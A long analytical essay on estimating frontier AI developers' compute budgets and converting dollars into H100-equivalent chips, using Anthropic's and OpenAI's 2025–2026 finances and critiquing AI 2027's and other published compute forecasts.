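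Anthropic's non-compute costs (N) are too high to be mostly salaries, though forecasters often equate the two. The company had about 5,300 employees in September, and its non-compute costs were running at $18 billion a year, or nearly $3.5 million per employee, before any stock pay. The cloud companies' share of sales is probably a large part of N, and it grows with revenue rather than headcount. It is therefore better to project N as a percentage of revenue. That percentage fell from 40% in the first quarter to 33% in the second and 27% in the third.

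Another easy mistake is to include costs that use no cash. Stock pay and the donation charges lower reported profit but leave the cash available for chips. Counting them would raise Anthropic's third-quarter non-compute costs from $4.6 billion to $7.7 billion and lower the estimated budget by about $12 billion a year.

### Money from investors, lenders and suppliers

The headline amount in a funding announcement is rarely what the developer will spend on compute. Anthropic's share sale and a private placement alongside it could raise up to $90.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At the middle of the price range, Anthropic would receive $84.6 billion after fees, and nothing from the shares that existing holders sell.

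A company can also hold the money it raises for years. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. In the third quarter, its sales covered its compute and other cash costs with $2.5 billion left over, so F in the budget equation was about minus $10 billion a year. Adding its latest $65 billion funding round to that year's compute budget would have produced an error larger than the whole budget.

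Net losses are no better a guide to how much outside money a developer needs. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that holders can exchange for shares, and accounting rules count a rise in the notes' value as a loss. In the first half of the year, Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion, but its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

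OpenAI depended on investors in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the company's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The difference of almost $21 billion is the most cash that outsiders could have had to supply for those costs, since OpenAI may have paid some of them in stock. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and a major shareholder.

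This overlap between suppliers and investors makes double counting likely. If a chip supplier invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends the money on that supplier's chips, the developer's budget grows by $10 billion. A forecaster who lists the investment as equity and the chip contract as supplier credit will record $20 billion.

Anthropic's funding is easy to double-count in several places. According to the announcement of its $65 billion round on the website of GIC, the Singaporean state investor, the total includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. A forecaster who counted those commitments when the companies first made them would count them again in the round. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested, and Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the buyers in a further $26 billion placement.

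A guarantee adds no money to the budget itself, because only the lenders' money buys chips. Dina reports that Broadcom, a chip supplier, is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, meaning it takes on the risk that the customer fails to pay. This can make lenders willing to finance chips that Anthropic could not otherwise have financed, or lower the interest they charge. Interest matters because Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic just below investment grade, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

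For a developer inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, F is the amount the parent allocates, which published accounts seldom show.

Outside finance is also the hardest term to project because it depends on expected revenue. Investors and suppliers put money into a developer when they think its sales will grow. If revenue falls short, outside finance is likely to fall too, so treating the two as independent makes the low end of the forecast too high.

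### Commitments that run for decades

Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045. Treating the full amount as Anthropic's compute budget for that year would overstate it about thirteenfold.

Dividing the total by the number of years doesn't help much either, because payments start low and rise as data centres open. Other published totals differ in what they include. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) finds another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments that the company leaves out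 of its total because the contracts don't fix the amounts.

The $70.7 billion in scheduled payments is close to a minimum for the year, since Anthropic has already signed these contracts and can sign more. It compares with roughly $22 billion of compute costs in the year to September 2026. So even without a revenue forecast, the filing gives good reason to expect Anthropic's compute spending to about triple.

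Some of that growth may reflect a change in how Anthropic pays for compute. In the first half of 2026 it rented almost all its compute and had capital expenditure of just $482 million. It now plans to buy some chips and install them in data centres that other companies operate. A developer that buys $40 billion of chips lasting four years spends the cash at the start but gets the compute over four years. In the equation that turns a budget into chips, this purchase counts as about $10 billion a year. Putting the full $40 billion into one year's budget would overstate the purchase's contribution fourfold.

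### A budget for late 2027

These figures are enough to forecast Anthropic's compute budget for the third quarter of 2027. The table uses three revenue growth rates and keeps non-compute costs at 27% of revenue. Outside finance comes to about $43 billion a year, assuming that the share sale goes ahead and that Anthropic spends the proceeds, together with the $132 billion it held in September, evenly over five years.

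| | No growth | 20% a quarter | 47% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the year to September 2027 | $68bn | $109bn | $195bn |
| Revenue run rate, July–September 2027 (R) | $68bn | $141bn | $317bn |
| Non-compute costs (N) | $18bn | $38bn | $86bn |
| Outside finance (F) | $43bn | $43bn | $43bn |
| **Compute budget, as a run rate (B)** | **$93bn** | **$146bn** | **$274bn** |

In the third quarter of 2026 the same run rate was $39 billion. The budget at least doubles in all three cases because Anthropic can draw on cash it had barely spent. The cases differ by a factor of three, almost entirely because of differences in revenue growth. Spending the cash over three years instead of five would add only $29 billion.

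The high case is doubtful because Anthropic would have to spend seven times as much on compute as it did a year before, and Digitec points out that Anthropic's sales would eventually be limited by the compute it has secured. The low case has a different problem, since a company with flat sales would have reason to save its cash. But it couldn't save all of it, because a year of flat sales would leave about $50 billion after non-compute costs, and $70.7 billion of payments would be due. If sales grew about 15% a quarter, they would cover those payments without outside money.

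### AI 2027's projection

Dean's projection of the leader's finances in AI 2027 is simpler. He projects revenue and compute costs separately and leaves out non-compute costs and outside finance.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4bn | $14bn | $45bn | $140bn |
| Compute cost | $6bn | $16bn | $40bn | $100bn |
| Compute as a multiple of revenue | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
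| Revenue minus compute | −$2bn | −$2bn | $5bn | $40bn |

The bottom row shows what the projection implies about finance. In 2024 and 2025 investors have to pay part of the compute bill and all other costs. By 2027 revenue covers the compute bill with $40 billion left over. If the leader's other costs were 27% of revenue, as Anthropic's were in the third quarter of 2026, they would come to $38 billion, and the company could cover its running costs without outside money.

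The company would still need money for construction, including the roughly $90 billion that Dean has it spend on its own data centres. If his $100 billion of compute costs covers only a year's use of those buildings and chips, the company has to find most of the money for them elsewhere.

Dean projects revenue by extending OpenAI's growth from $1 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024, assuming that growth slows gradually from 4x a year to 3.1x. One objection is that two yearly figures from one company are too few to establish a trend. Defenders of the projection reply that several revenue figures are available for each year, but these also go back only about two years, so they can show that growth was steady but not how long a company can sustain it.

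The forecasting firm FutureSearch tried to fill this gap with a longer history. It projected that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading developer, would reach $100 billion of annual revenue in mid-2027. It found that the fastest-growing companies had been taking less and less time to go from $1 billion to $100 billion. Doing so in four years would be a record, but would fit that trend. Revenue would have to grow 3.2x a year, almost exactly the growth Dean assumes.

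The list of the fastest-growing companies makes the projection more credible by showing that such growth is possible. It is only weak evidence of how probable that growth is, because it leaves out companies that grew quickly to a few billion dollars in revenue and then stalled. FutureSearch also estimated demand and prices for different kinds of AI agent, from customer service to research, but those estimates depend on agents becoming as capable as the scenario describes. The revenue forecast therefore isn't independent evidence for the scenario's pace of progress.

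Dean's figures also mix up run rates and yearly totals. At his growth rate, a company with $45 billion of revenue in 2026 would end the year at a run rate of about $76 billion, above the $50 billion he gives. A year-end run rate of $50 billion would imply only about $30 billion of revenue for the year.

A second error is in the growth rate of compute spending. Dean infers from the estimated cost of training GPT-4 that OpenAI's compute spending rose "11-22x/year" between 2022 and 2024. His inputs are $100 million for a training run that took 20% to 40% of the 2022 budget, and compute spending of $5.4 billion in 2024. These imply that spending grew 11 to 22 times over the two years, or 3.3 to 4.7 times a year. The error doesn't affect his forecast, which he derives from the growth in the leader's chips, but anyone quoting the historical rate should correct it.

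### OpenAI's own forecast

A forecaster can also start from the developer's internal plans. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) do this for OpenAI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They estimate its spending on research and development compute from 2018 to 2025, using its non-profit tax returns and Epoch AI's later estimates. They then convert the dollars into computing operations, which takes some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. They find that compute grew at a roughly constant percentage rate.

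For later years, the projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in 2025. It assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Beyond 2030, the projection continues the growth rate from the last year of OpenAI's forecast.

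The slowdown matters to them because of a model that links compute to AI agents' *time horizon*. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. The time horizon at 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on compute as well. If both kinds of compute grow in step, then

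growth of time horizon = c × growth of research and development compute,

where c is a constant estimated from past data and both growth rates are logarithmic. If compute's growth rate halves, the doubling time of the time horizon goes from seven months to fourteen. With OpenAI's forecast as the input, agents reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

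Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Under the model, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers used compute. The line flattened a little at the top, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

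The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a possibility central to AI 2027, that AI systems speed up algorithmic research without needing more compute. The more serious weakness for forecasting compute is that the model uses a spending forecast OpenAI made before the revenue growth of 2026. Spending forecasts depend on expected sales, and a developer that earns more than it planned can order more chips, so the slowdown after 2028 could come later or be smaller.

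The series also can't go directly into the budget equation because it leaves out inference, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A developer could slow its research spending while its total compute kept growing at the same rate, or the other way round.

### When funding might run out

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that a lack of funding will end the current growth of the largest training systems by about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If costs keep growing at that rate, about 2.35x a year, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls "borderline plausible", and about $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would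 fund based on AI as it was in 2025.

The computing power of training systems had been growing 3.55x a year, because spending was growing and computing power per dollar was improving about 1.4x a year. Once spending stops growing, computing power grows only about 1.4x a year. From 2022 to 2028 the power of the largest system would have risen about 2,000-fold. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

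A commenter under the essay starts from chip supply instead, using the same growth factors as Dean's forecast. He or she expects chip production to keep growing 1.3x a year and chips to improve 1.2x a year, or 1.56x combined, partly because Nvidia and other suppliers would have to cut their profit margins if buyers stopped raising their spending. Nesov answers that margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost and can fall only once, which would save less than three of the 22 years. He is right about margins, but that leaves open whether factories would keep expanding after spending stopped growing. For that to happen, someone would have to pay for the extra chips or chips would have to become much cheaper.

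We can test the first half of his argument against 2026 revenue. If a $140 billion system lasts four years, it costs about $35 billion a year before electricity and other running costs. A developer that spent half its compute budget on such a system would need a budget of about $70 billion a year. Anthropic already owes almost exactly that amount for the year to September 2027, and it could pay this from revenue if sales grew 15% a quarter. It could also buy the whole system with its cash and the proceeds of its share sale. The cost of a system of this size in 2028 is therefore no longer borderline for at least one developer.

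The $770 billion system is harder to fund, since by the same calculation it requires a compute budget of about $385 billion a year. If compute takes 58% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, the developer needs revenue of about $660 billion. Anthropic would reach that in four years if its revenue grew 1.8x a year, which is far below its recent pace but very fast for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the cost of the contracts it has already signed, and that it could struggle to pay if demand for its products is close to saturation.

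Nesov's claim was conditional on commercial success, and revenue of $660 billion would surely count as the success he had in mind. Sales in 2026 are consistent with his claim and make it much more likely that the condition will be met, at least through 2028. Meeting it in 2030 still depends on revenue continuing to grow by about 80% a year after the current surge ends.

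## Converting a budget in dollars into computing power

In the middle case above, Anthropic has a compute budget of $146 billion a year in late 2027. At $1 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 16.7 million H100e, but at $3 it would pay for only 5.6 million. An error in the price can therefore distort the forecast as much as an error in revenue growth.

The conversion divides the developer's spending rate by the effective price and by the 8,760 hours in a year. All 8,760 hours count even if some chips sit idle, because developers mostly pay for capacity whether they use it or not. For example, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

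### The spending rate at the end of a year

The rate of spending at the end of a year equals the year's total spending multiplied by ln g / (1 − 1/g), where g is the yearly growth factor. This is the inverse of the revenue formula above. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, so g is 2.4 and the multiplier is 1.50. Its spending rate was therefore $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024. If growth continued at the same pace through the end of 2025, the rate by then was $24.4 billion a year.

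The second figure, the rate at the end of 2025, is less certain because it relies on a yearly total from only one side of that date. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that puts 2026 compute spending at $50 billion. Using that total as well gives a rate of about $27 billion.

Growth within a year is rarely smooth. If OpenAI's spending grew 3.6-fold during 2025 instead of 2.4-fold, and still totaled $16.3 billion, its annual rate was $8.0 billion at the start of the year and $28.9 billion at the end. Late growth therefore lowers the estimated rate at the start of a year and raises it at the end. For this reason, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending rate at the end of 2024 at $3.58 billion a year, below the $4 billion that smooth growth would give. Other growth curves give estimates from $2.5 billion to $5 billion.

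### Renting

A rental price covers the chip, the building, the electricity and the cloud company's profit. Cloud companies quote it per chip, so the forecaster has to convert it to a price per H100e. In August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis found typical prices of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for Nvidia's newer GB200. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so both cost about $1.30 per H100e-hour.

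Prices also depend on when the customer signed and for how long. One-year rentals of H100s cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 by late 2024. In 2026 Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, starting in October. Epoch AI presumes that these are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, and counts them as about 280,000 H100e. If so, Google would be paying $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the typical price a year earlier.

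If a developer has both kinds of contract, each kind of spending needs its own conversion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, about half of it on short-term compute. If, for illustration, the long-term half cost $1.40 per H100e-hour and the short-term half cost the $4.50 that Google is paying, the long-term half would buy about 1.6 million H100e and the short-term half about 0.5 million. The effective price would be nearly $2.20 per H100e-hour. Applying $1.40 to the whole bill would give 3.2 million H100e, about 50% too high.

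### Owning

The $40 billion chip purchase described above counts as $10 billion a year over four years. In Dean's forecast, hardware costs about $20,000 per H100e in 2026, including servers and networking but not the building. At that price, $40 billion buys 2 million H100e, which works out to $0.57 per H100e-hour over the four years.

The yearly cost has to be divided by the ownership price. Dividing the $10 billion by a rental price of $1.50 an hour gives only 760,000 H100e, and dividing the full $40 billion by it gives 3 million. When the number of purchased chips is known, it is simpler to count them directly and convert only the rented part of the budget.

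The hourly cost of ownership is an estimate. If the chips last six years instead of four, it falls from $0.57 to $0.38. If the buyer borrows the money at 10% and repays it over four years, it rises to $0.72. These figures exclude the building, electricity and staff, so the difference between these figures and a rental price is not all profit for the cloud company.

Google is the clearest case of a developer getting compute cheaply by owning its chips. It designs its own, called TPUs, and pays no cloud company's margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar power. Epoch AI infers from this that Google DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 per H100e-hour. About $8.8 billion a year would pay for 1 million H100e at $1 per hour, but only 625,000 at $1.60, roughly what OpenAI was paying at the end of 2025. Comparing the two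 companies' spending directly would therefore understate DeepMind's compute.

Leasing equipment falls between renting cloud computing and owning chips. Anthropic has five-year leases on TPU equipment from Broadcom, with rent totaling about $161.2 billion excluding interest, according to Tom's Hardware. That averages about $32 billion a year. A forecaster has to add the interest and check whether the rent includes space and electricity before comparing it with a cloud price.

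### Two estimates of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity (0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025), which allows an estimate of its compute that doesn't depend on what it paid. To convert this capacity into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation. This is reasonable because OpenAI rented mainly Nvidia chips, mostly on multi-year contracts.

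The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more computing per watt. One megawatt can power about 690 H100e of computing capacity with H100s, or about 1,210 with GB200s. The 1.9 GW would therefore power 1.3 million H100e if OpenAI had only H100s and 2.3 million if it had only GB200s. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million for the actual mix.

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from the cloud bill and follows the steps above. For both estimates, Epoch AI draws random values for all the uncertain inputs many times and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results (*AI Chip Users*, 2026).

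| OpenAI's compute in H100e (90% interval) | From power | From cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Growth during 2025 | 4.5x | 3.2x |

The estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI didn't say whether its figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they cover only the equipment. If they cover the whole site, the 2025 estimate based on them could fall to just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI prefers the equipment-only reading in part because it agrees better with the estimate from spending, so that choice partly explains the close match.

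For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending is 32% higher than the one from power. If spending grew smoothly, the estimate from power implies that OpenAI was paying about $3.00 per H100e-hour, and the estimate from spending implies about $2.30. For the end of 2025, the implied prices are $1.60 and $1.70. Both 2024 prices are believable. H100s had rented for about $3 the year before, so if OpenAI was still paying 2023 contract prices, the estimate from power is about right. This is an inference from market prices, since OpenAI's contracts are private.

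Timing could also explain the gap. If spending grew late in 2025, so that the rate at the end of 2024 was $8.0 billion instead of $10.2 billion, a price of $2.30 gives 399,000 H100e, close to the estimate from power. The same assumption would raise the estimate from spending for the end of 2025 to about 1.9 million H100e, still inside both intervals. Rounding also contributes a little, because a disclosed 0.6 GW could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65 GW, an error of up to 8%, while the same rounding changes 1.9 GW by less than 3%.

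Epoch AI uses the estimate from power because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for the specific dates, whereas the bill covers whole years. That is a good reason, but the choice greatly affects any extrapolation. Another year of growth at 4.5x would take OpenAI from 1.74 million H100e to 7.9 million, while 3.2x would take it from 1.64 million to 5.3 million. Two points with errors this large aren't enough to establish a growth rate, and a rate calculated from one column's 2024 figure and the other's 2025 figure would be even less reliable.

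### Why Anthropic's bill looks too small

Anthropic's numbers are less consistent with each other than OpenAI's. Its cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but its electrical capacity at the end of the year was supposedly about three quarters of OpenAI's.

| End of 2025, or year 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill for the year | $6.8bn | $16.3bn | 42% |
| Spending rate at year end | about $12bn | $24–27bn | 45–50% |
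| Compute, estimated from power | 1.19 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 68% |
| Power | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 74% |

Anthropic's prospectus now makes it possible to check the first of Epoch AI's candidate explanations, late growth. Tom's Hardware reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the prospectus, gives $7.3 billion for the whole year. That is slightly more than the $6.8 billion cloud bill, perhaps because it includes other infrastructure. On these figures, the second half accounted for about 68% of the year's spending, compared with about 63% if growth had been smooth.

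Anthropic's spending ran at an average annual rate of almost $10 billion in the second half of 2025 and more than $13 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the rate at the turn of the year was about $12 billion. That is 45% to 50% of OpenAI's rate, depending on which of the two OpenAI figures is used. A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that Anthropic's bill has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. At those growth rates, if Anthropic's bill for the year were 42% of OpenAI's, its spending rate at the end of the year would be 47% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's faster growth late in the year therefore closes only a small part of the gap.

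Cheaper chips could explain most of the remaining gap. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 and was spending $12 billion a year, it was paying about $1.15 per H100e-hour, roughly 30% less than OpenAI. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI describes as relatively cheap, and on Google's TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the latest TPU costs 44% less than Nvidia chips. If two thirds of Anthropic's fleet were that much cheaper and the rest cost what OpenAI pays, Anthropic's average cost would be 29% lower than OpenAI's. But the 44% is what the chips' owner saves, and Amazon and Google may not pass all of it on to Anthropic.

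Differences in power efficiency explain very little. A megawatt of Trainium2 chips provides about 750 H100e, compared with about 980 for Anthropic's other chips. But Trainium2 makes up only about half of Anthropic's capacity, and OpenAI's fleet includes older Nvidia chips that are less efficient than Trainium2. In Epoch AI's models, the two fleets have nearly the same average, 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and about 890 for OpenAI. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate of Anthropic's compute by only 15%.

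Accounting is harder to assess. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a report that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion of cash in 2024 and that more than half of this was a one-off payment for access to data centres. If the 2025 bill left out compute that Anthropic had already paid for, it understated what the chips cost, but nobody has shown that this happened. The same article puts Anthropic's 2024 Amazon bill at $1.35 billion, a little over half of its reported cloud spending that year, so a leaked bill from one supplier shouldn't be treated as the total.

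The power figure could also be wrong, since it comes from a memo in which OpenAI described a competitor to its own investors. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. At the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for compute, 842,000 H100e, Anthropic would have had 48% as much compute as OpenAI, and the discrepancy with spending would disappear. So low a figure is unlikely, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at the time, and another in Mississippi that Anthropic probably used had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. If anything, OpenAI would have had reason to make Anthropic look smaller to investors.

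Anthropic therefore most likely had somewhat more than 1 million H100e and paid less for each than OpenAI did. Applying OpenAI's price of $1.60 to Anthropic's spending rate of $12 billion would have given an estimate of about 860,000 H100e.

### Compute that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models

The comparison between the two companies also depends on whether their figures count the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic's bill and estimated compute include these chips, while OpenAI's figures probably leave out the ones Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models.

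Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's chips could increase OpenAI's fleet by at most about 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. In May, Epoch had put the upper bound at 50%.

The amount is smaller for Anthropic, which paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. If that share was 20% to 40% of the price, the sales were worth $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. The chips used for these sales were only about 10% of Anthropic's total because most of its compute went to research and training.

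The 68% in the table above counts the cloud companies' sales for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Treating both companies the same way lowers Anthropic's share. It had 62% as much compute as OpenAI without those sales (about 1.07 million H100e to 1.74 million) and 55% with them (1.19 million to about 2.2 million). Correcting the bills in the same way also widens the gap in spending, so the difference in accounting can't be why Anthropic's bill looks small.

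Whether to count Microsoft's chips depends on what is being forecast. OpenAI can't move them to its own research, so a forecast of its research compute should leave them out. A forecast of the compute used to run OpenAI's models should include them and add their cost to the budget before dividing by a price. OpenAI doesn't pay for these chips, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales, so leaving them out now matches its accounts.

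### The price implied by AI 2027

Dividing a forecast's spending by its compute gives the price the forecaster assumed, perhaps without noticing. Dean's usage table, one of his two spending series, implies the hourly prices worked out above, which rise in 2027 without explanation.

The table below spreads his forecasts of hardware and data centre costs over the four years he expects chips to last, so that they can be compared with these prices.

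| Dollars per H100e-hour | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | $1.14 | $0.71 | $0.57 | $0.43 |
| New hardware with its data centre | $1.54 | $1.04 | $0.68 | $0.48 |
| **Price implied by the usage table** | **$2.47** | **$1.43** | **$0.86** | **$1.27** |

Until 2026 the implied price and the cost of building new capacity both fall, and the margin between them narrows. In 2027 the cost falls by another 30%, but the implied price rises by almost half, to more than two and a half times the cost. The increase comes all at once. The price implied by the quarterly figures is $1.30 in the first quarter of 2027, $1.27 in the second, $1.14 in the third and $1.37 in the fourth.

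Dean still expects computing power per dollar to improve 1.2x in 2027, despite the competition for chips he expects that year. That would lower the price from $0.86 to about $0.72, so the competition doesn't seem to explain the rise.

Dean doesn't discuss the implied price, so any other explanation is inference. The 2027 spending may include part of the $90 billion he projects the leading developer will spend on its own data centres, counted when the developer pays it instead of spread over the chips' lives. That sum is large enough to account for the rise, but nothing in the table indicates that he included it. Alternatively, cloud companies may charge much higher margins once chips are scarce. Rental prices did rise in 2026, but the table shows them falling that year.

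Dean more likely filled in the spending row with rough, round numbers. If the price had fallen by a factor of 1.4 in 2026, his average rate, and 1.2 in 2027, it would have gone from $1.43 to $1.02 and then to $0.85. His spending is about $6 billion below what those prices imply for 2026 and about $40 billion above what they imply for 2027. The usage table is therefore a poor source for future prices, and relying on it would lead to large errors, since $100 billion a year buys 13.3 million H100e at the table's 2026 price but only 9.0 million at its 2027 price.

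## How the forecasts compare with measured compute and revenue

Dean published his forecast in April 2025. By December 2026, enough figures were available to check most of it for 2025 and some of it for 2026. The outcomes below are for OpenAI, which probably had the most compute at the end of 2025. They also cover Anthropic where its revenue was higher than OpenAI's.

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
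|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold |
| Leader's share, late 2025 | 9% | 8.7% of chips sold |
| Leader's compute, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $12.5bn or $16bn | $16.3bn |
| Revenue, 2025 | $14bn | $13.1bn |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $30bn or $40bn | about $50bn planned |
| Revenue, 2026 | $45bn | OpenAI about $35bn; Anthropic $33bn in nine months |
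| Revenue run rate, end of 2026 | $50bn | OpenAI about $50bn in November; Anthropic about $68bn in the third quarter |

For 2025, every forecast is within about 10% of the outcome except the lower of the two spending series. OpenAI spent 30% more than the amount in that series.

The 2026 outcomes are less certain. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend the $50 billion on compute. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports operating losses of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third. Adding revenue to these losses gives total costs of about $17 billion and $21 billion. Compute at $50 billion a year would be about two thirds of costs at that rate, so the plan is believable. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion, Dean's higher figure will be 20% too low and the lower one 40% too low.

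OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is also partly an estimate. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The annualized run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). With about $6 billion for the first quarter and $12.5 billion for the fourth, the total for the year is roughly $35 billion.

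Nobody has yet counted the world stock for the end of 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected it to grow two- to threefold during the year, to between 40 and 60 million H100e. It expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold, to 7 million. Dean forecasts 40 million for the world and, at his 14% share, 5.6 million for the leader. If the world stock reaches 60 million and OpenAI reaches 7 million, both of those forecasts will have been too low, and OpenAI's share will be 12% rather than 14%.

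### Errors behind the matching totals

Dean's forecast of the world stock was close because two errors cancelled. If the stock tripled during 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it was about 6.7 million H100e at the start of that year. Dean started from 8.5 million and had it grow only 2.1x. Dean and Epoch AI rate chips against the H100 in effectively the same way, although they may differ on which older chips to include. Another year of threefold growth would put the actual stock 50% above Dean's forecast, because his high starting point would no longer make up for his low growth rate.

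Spending plans were a good guide to how much compute the industry as a whole would add in 2025, but a much less reliable guide to how much each company would add. xAI had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers for the year, from which Dean calculated that it would add 1.3 million H100e. By Epoch AI's estimates, it added only about 0.4 million. Google added about 3.6 million, against a forecast of 2.2 million. The forecast for Meta was close, at 1.6 million against an actual 1.5 million.

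The largest error was in electrical power. In the AI 2027 forecast, Dean expected the world's AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, but Juijn and colleagues estimate that they needed about 30 GW. Dean assumed about 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling, while OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, probably for the computing equipment alone. Someone who checked the forecast in gigawatts would therefore conclude that the world had built twice as much computing power as expected, when it had built only about 10% more.

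### Which chips to divide by

OpenAI's share of running chips is quite different from its share of all chips sold. A chip maker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, as Epoch AI explains in its notes on chip ownership. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing delivered hardware took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Some delays affect the whole industry, as in early 2025, when many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 waited months because the racks overheated.

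The faster the stock grows, the more a delay raises the share. When the stock triples every year, it grows by about a third every quarter, so a one-quarter delay raises any share by about a third, and a two-quarter delay by more than 70%. If the stock only doubled each year, the same delays would raise the share by 19% and 41%.

| Share of the world's compute, end of 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with the chips Microsoft uses to sell its models | Five largest developers |
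|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold (20 million H100e) | 9% | 11% | 31% |
| Running, one-quarter delay (16 million) | 11% | 14% | 38% |
| Running, two-quarter delay (12 million) | 15% | 18% | 51% |

The last column somewhat overstates the effect of a long delay. Epoch AI subtracts uninstalled chips from Google's and Meta's fleets, so a longer delay would also lower the estimates for those two developers.

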